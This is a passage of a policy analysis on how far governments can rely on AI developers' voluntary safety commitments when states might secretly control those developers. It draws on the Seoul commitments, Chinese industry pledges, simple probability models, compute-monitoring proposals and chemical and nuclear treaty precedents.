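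Whether a state's role becomes known also depends on the kind of state. The Crypto AG operation became known because intelligence officers wrote histories of it and somebody gave them to reporters. The vitamin C documents came out because American courts can make companies hand over their files. A state that keeps fewer records, or companies that never face a foreign court, may leave nothing to find. Crypto AG's owners stayed hidden for 50 years, and most of today's AI developers are less than 15 years old, so the absence of a comparable scandal among them is weak evidence that there is nothing to expose.

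Archives that open for reasons unrelated to any one company would be a better source. When East Germany collapsed, for example, researchers gained access to its secret police files, which covered companies that had never been in the news. Researchers could list the companies a state had dealt with and score the signals visible at the time before checking the files. They would also need to score companies that had no arrangement with the secret police, to measure the rate of false alarms.

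## What uncertain state control means for company safety commitments

Governments have to decide how far to rely on AI developers' safety commitments before any archives reveal which developers took orders from a state. A developer makes these commitments on its own behalf, not its government's. If the government can make the developer break them, they are worth less than they appear, and outsiders often can't tell whether the government has that power.

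### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu. Two other signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are from the United Arab Emirates, and the institute is a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government. Four more organisations joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

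Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, each signatory commits to defining thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to publishing a safety framework that explains how it will keep risks below them. "In the extreme", it commits not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot do so.

The frameworks were due by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. G42 had published its framework. If the eight had been chosen at random, all three Chinese companies would be among them only about 5% of the time, so the Chinese companies probably do differ from the rest. But the difference is in whether they keep promises, which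 is not evidence about who controls them.

Some companies that did publish frameworks have since weakened them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at specified danger levels. The reviewers gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe.

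Chinese developers made a separate set of promises in December 2024 through the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release and disclose their safety measures, but not to stop developing a model that proved too dangerous. China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom also signed. The Chinese government owns both carriers, but these signatures do not commit it to anything.

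An updated version in July 2025 asked signatories to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek was absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

Some developers have also agreed to let governments test their models. Four did so at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but by the following April three had reportedly not given the British testing institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. American companies made further voluntary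 promises in the White House accord of September 2026.

In May 2026, the presidents of the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

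None of the announced terms requires either government to make its companies keep their safety promises. The incident channel depends on companies, because a government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. A government that controls a developer can demand this information but can also suppress it. Public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

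### Overriding, enforcing or hiding behind a promise

A government that controls a developer can override the company's safety promise, for example by ordering it to finish a military model that exceeds its own risk threshold. The Seoul text does not cover government overrides. It allows home governments to contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", so a government could also press for a threshold high enough that it would not need to order a breach.

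Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, whatever the vendor's policy. A developer's promise about how customers may use a model therefore gives little protection once the developer has published the weights.

The same power can make a promise more reliable if the government uses it to enforce that promise. California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The maximum civil penalties are $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, small sums for a company with billions in revenue. China already enforces detailed rules on what models may write and could probably enforce safety thresholds too. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require such thresholds.

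A government can also use company promises to avoid making its own. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that Zhipu signed the company commitments, but China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, the governments' statement at the 2024 summit. Beijing could point to a Chinese signature without taking on any obligation. That doesn't show that Beijing told Zhipu to sign, since a company seeking foreign customers had its own reasons to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, thinks Beijing backs the Chinese AI safety association that hosted the July 2025 update mainly to take part in global discussions.

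Washington can also use companies' safety promises as cover for opposing rules, even if it does not control the companies. At Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), less than two months after American companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House.

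### How likely a promise is to hold

Suppose a company would keep a promise 90% of the time if left alone. There is a 50% chance that its government can override the promise, and a 40% chance that a government with that power would use it. Then

chance that the promise holds = 0.90 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.72, or 72%.

The formula assumes that an override always breaks the promise and that the company's own reliability does not depend on the government. The 40% must also refer to a fixed period. A government with a 10% chance of overriding the promise each year would have a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five years.

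New evidence about control changes the 50%. The table applies likelihood ratios from the earlier illustrations, on the assumption that they hold for the power to override a safety promise:

| Evidence | Chance the government can override | Chance the promise holds |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting estimate | 50% | 72% |
| Company has a party organisation (ratio 1.06) | 51% | 71% |
| State investor has an important veto (ratio 6) | 86% | 59% |
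| Company refused an unwelcome demand (ratio 0.18) | 15% | 85% |
| Proof of control | 100% | 54% |
| Proof of independence | 0% | 90% |

The chance that the promise holds is most sensitive to the company's own reliability. Raising that reliability by ten percentage points adds 8 points to the chance. Lowering the government's willingness to override the promise by ten points adds 4.5, and lowering its power to do so by ten points adds 3.6. If the company would keep its word only half the time, the chance falls from 72% to 40%. An analyst with little time may therefore learn more from whether a company has kept earlier promises than from who owns its shares.

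The 90% figure is generous for many companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made in 2023. The six best performers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each scored at least 60%. These scores cannot simply replace the 90% in the formula, because they are based on public information, and a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score badly.

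State control can also raise the chance that a promise holds. Take a careless company that would comply only 50% of the time on its own. If its government has control, say there is a 10% chance that it overrides the promise, a 50% chance that it enforces the promise and achieves 95% compliance, and a 40% chance that it does nothing. Compliance under state control is then

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.675, or about 68%.

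In this company's case, proof of state control would be reassuring. An analyst needs to ask what the government wants, as well as what it can do, before relying on any promise.

An agreement that needs several companies to comply is more fragile than a promise by one. If five companies each have a 72% chance of keeping a promise and decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is only 19%. If they instead share a government that has a 20% chance of overriding all of them, and each has a 90% chance of complying when it doesn't, each company's chance is still 72%, but the chance that all five comply rises to 47% (0.90⁵ × 0.80). The chance that all five break the promise at once also rises, from about 0.2% to at least 20%. Adding more companies from the same country therefore gives little protection against a decision by their government.

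### Democracies can override promises too

The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its two restrictions was an attempt to override them, even though Anthropic refused. Courts and a free press don't rule out such attempts, especially during a war.

Foreign governments may also think that a democracy has more control over its companies than it does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that they saw the private company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Washington can override an American company, while an American analyst puts it at 20%. With the other figures unchanged, the Chinese analyst gives the company's promise a 61% chance of holding, and the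 American gives it 83%.

In either country, a broken promise doesn't prove that the government overrode it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026, the same month as the Pentagon's ultimatum, but the Pentagon's demand had nothing to do with pausing development. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone may lose ground to others. Competition can explain the change without government pressure.

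### Asking governments to co-sign

A government could co-sign its companies' safety commitments and promise not to order or pressure a company to break them, and to tell the other signatories if it ever did. It could do this without admitting that it controls the company. If the government's promise were legally binding, the government would be responsible for breaking it, whether or not the company's act could be attributed to the state.

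If co-signature halved the chance that a government would use its power, from 40% to 20%, the chance in the main example would rise from 72% to 81%. Whether it would do so depends on what the government would lose by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure its rivals, identify two difficulties. If powerful AI gave a country a large enough advantage, the gains from breaking a promise could exceed any damage to its reputation. The country's leaders may also be replaced or change their minds. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting rule for large training runs within 15 months of its adoption.

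Governments may not agree to co-sign safety commitments. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and recommends narrow talks combined with tight export controls. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese regulators care mostly about political content, so proposals about losing control of AI are unlikely to get far, but joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse may be possible. This may understate official interest in loss of control, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk. A narrow promise, such as preventing models from helping terrorists make a biological weapon, is probably the best one to co-sign because neither government gains by breaking it.

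### Reporting government orders

Companies could also promise to publish an override notice whenever a government ordered them to break a commitment.

A duty to report government overrides is least useful in secretive countries, where outsiders need it most. In the main example, there is a 20% chance of an override. Suppose 70% of companies that received such an order would report it where reporting is legal, and 5% would where it is a crime. If no notice appears, the chance that an override has happened falls to about 7% where reporting is legal, but only to about 19% where it is a crime. The chance that the company's promise is holding rises to 84% and 73%, respectively.

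A company under a secrecy order may still be able to lawfully announce that it no longer meets a particular commitment, without giving the reason. The Seoul signatories have agreed to publish changes in their approach and the reasons for them. A company could also state every month that it has received no order, and stop when that is no longer true. But a court might treat stopping as an illegal disclosure, and a company under state control could keep publishing the statement.

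The best solution is for governments that co-sign a company's safety commitments to exempt override notices from their secrecy laws. A government that refuses may just be protecting legitimate intelligence work, so refusal is weak evidence that it plans to override the commitments.

### Checks that do not depend on who is in charge

A government's testing institute can check whether a company has kept its promise, but a rival state would have little reason to trust the result, since the testers work for the government most able to order the company to break it. If the company publishes its model's weights, a foreign government can run its own tests without anyone's permission. But these tests cover only the released version, and by then anyone can have a copy.

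Monitoring computing power could reveal prohibited work earlier. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime in which governments would

- ban training runs above a set amount of computing
- move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres
- track new chips from the factory to those data centres
- let other countries verify that they had done all this

A hidden government order would not by itself defeat these checks, because inspectors would look at what the chips were doing, not at who gave the instructions. The checks currently look feasible because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

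But a state could evade the checks by training a model on smuggled chips, using a military data centre that it refused to open, or dividing a training run among many sites too small to need monitoring. Barnett's last resort for chips that nobody trusts is to switch them off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would also end their commercial use.

Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which compounds to a factor of 27 to 216,000 over three years. A limit that stops a dangerous model today might therefore not stop an equally dangerous one three years later.

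A model is also much harder to contain once it exists. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no inspector could confirm that a state had deleted every copy. Physical checks therefore work better for a promise not to train a model than for a promise not to use one. They also can't show whether a company assessed its model's risks honestly.

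### Two treaties under which states answer for private firms

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on promises by states rather than by chemical companies. Each member state promises never to make chemical weapons or help anyone else make them. It must also make doing so a crime for everyone on its territory, including companies. A member state therefore cannot order a private company to make a nerve agent without breaking its own promise.

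Members must also declare private plants that handle certain chemicals. For chemicals with large industrial uses, such as phosgene, they must declare each site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and international inspectors may visit those that make more than 200 tonnes. Both rules apply whether or not the state controls the plant.

The convention has not stopped every determined government. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The convention's strongest check is that members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none had done so by 2025. Even the United States, a democracy, has a law that lets its president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

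The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol deals with uncertain state control more directly. The agency's inspectors had concentrated on the nuclear material that states declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. The protocol's 1997 model text requires a state to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the research uses no nuclear material. The state must also make "every reasonable effort" to provide the same kind of information about private enrichment and reprocessing research outside its control. The duty is weaker when the state lacks control, but the state cannot leave a laboratory out just because it is private.

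About 140 states apply the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. An AI agreement could copy its two levels of duty by requiring a government to declare every large training run it funded or directed, and to make every reasonable effort to find and report the others. The comparison is limited because chemists know which substances make a nerve agent and nuclear inspectors know which materials make a bomb, but there is no agreed list of dangerous AI models. AI models can also be copied, unlike sarin or enriched uranium.

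### Relying on promises in proportion to the evidence

Until such an agreement exists, governments can decide how far to rely on a company's promise by considering how much they would lose if it were broken. Suppose inspections that would prevent any breach cost $10 million. At a 72% chance of compliance, relying on the promise instead is worthwhile only if a breach would cost less than about $36 million ($10 million divided by 0.28). Evidence that the company has refused its government raises that limit to about $65 million. If a breach would cost $1 billion, the chance of compliance would have to be 99%. Even proof that the company is independent of its government would not be enough, because the company itself keeps its word only 90% of the time.

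One possible scale is:

| Evidence available | What another government might reasonably do |
|---|---|
| Signed promise only | Exchange information that is already close to public |
| Published framework and a record of following it | Share routine safety research |
| Also a co-signature and a workable duty to report orders | Hold joint tests and reduce some inspections |
| Physical checks that also cover military sites | Limit its own AI development in return |

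A scale like this would put an independent company at a disadvantage if its country's laws prevented it from proving its independence. The company might then see less reason to make promises. Governments would also be tempted to grade their own companies generously and their rivals' harshly. Publishing the evidence for each grade would make biased grades easier to spot, though some of the evidence would be classified.

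### The case for company promises

Company promises can be worth having even if nobody knows who controls the company. Suppose a company would take a safety measure 60% of the time without a promise and 90% of the time with one. In the main example, the promise raises the overall chance of the measure being taken from 48% to 72%. Even if the government certainly had the power to override it, the promise would raise the chance from 36% to 54%, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 24.

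In another commentary, Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that voluntary commitments cannot replace regulation but can provide "a floor for establishing consensus" on preventing the worst risks. Zhang and colleagues give some evidence for this, reporting that companies' frameworks helped shape the binding rules in the EU, California and New York. A government that would not accept a foreign inspector today might later accept a rule its own companies already follow.

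The benefit is much smaller if companies promise only what they were going to do anyway. If the company would have taken the measure 88% of the time without a promise, the promise adds less than 2 percentage points. The study of the White House commitments recommends that companies publish what they changed because of their promises, since outsiders can seldom tell. But a written promise also lets outsiders see when a company weakens it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could spot the weakened pause pledges because the earlier versions were public.
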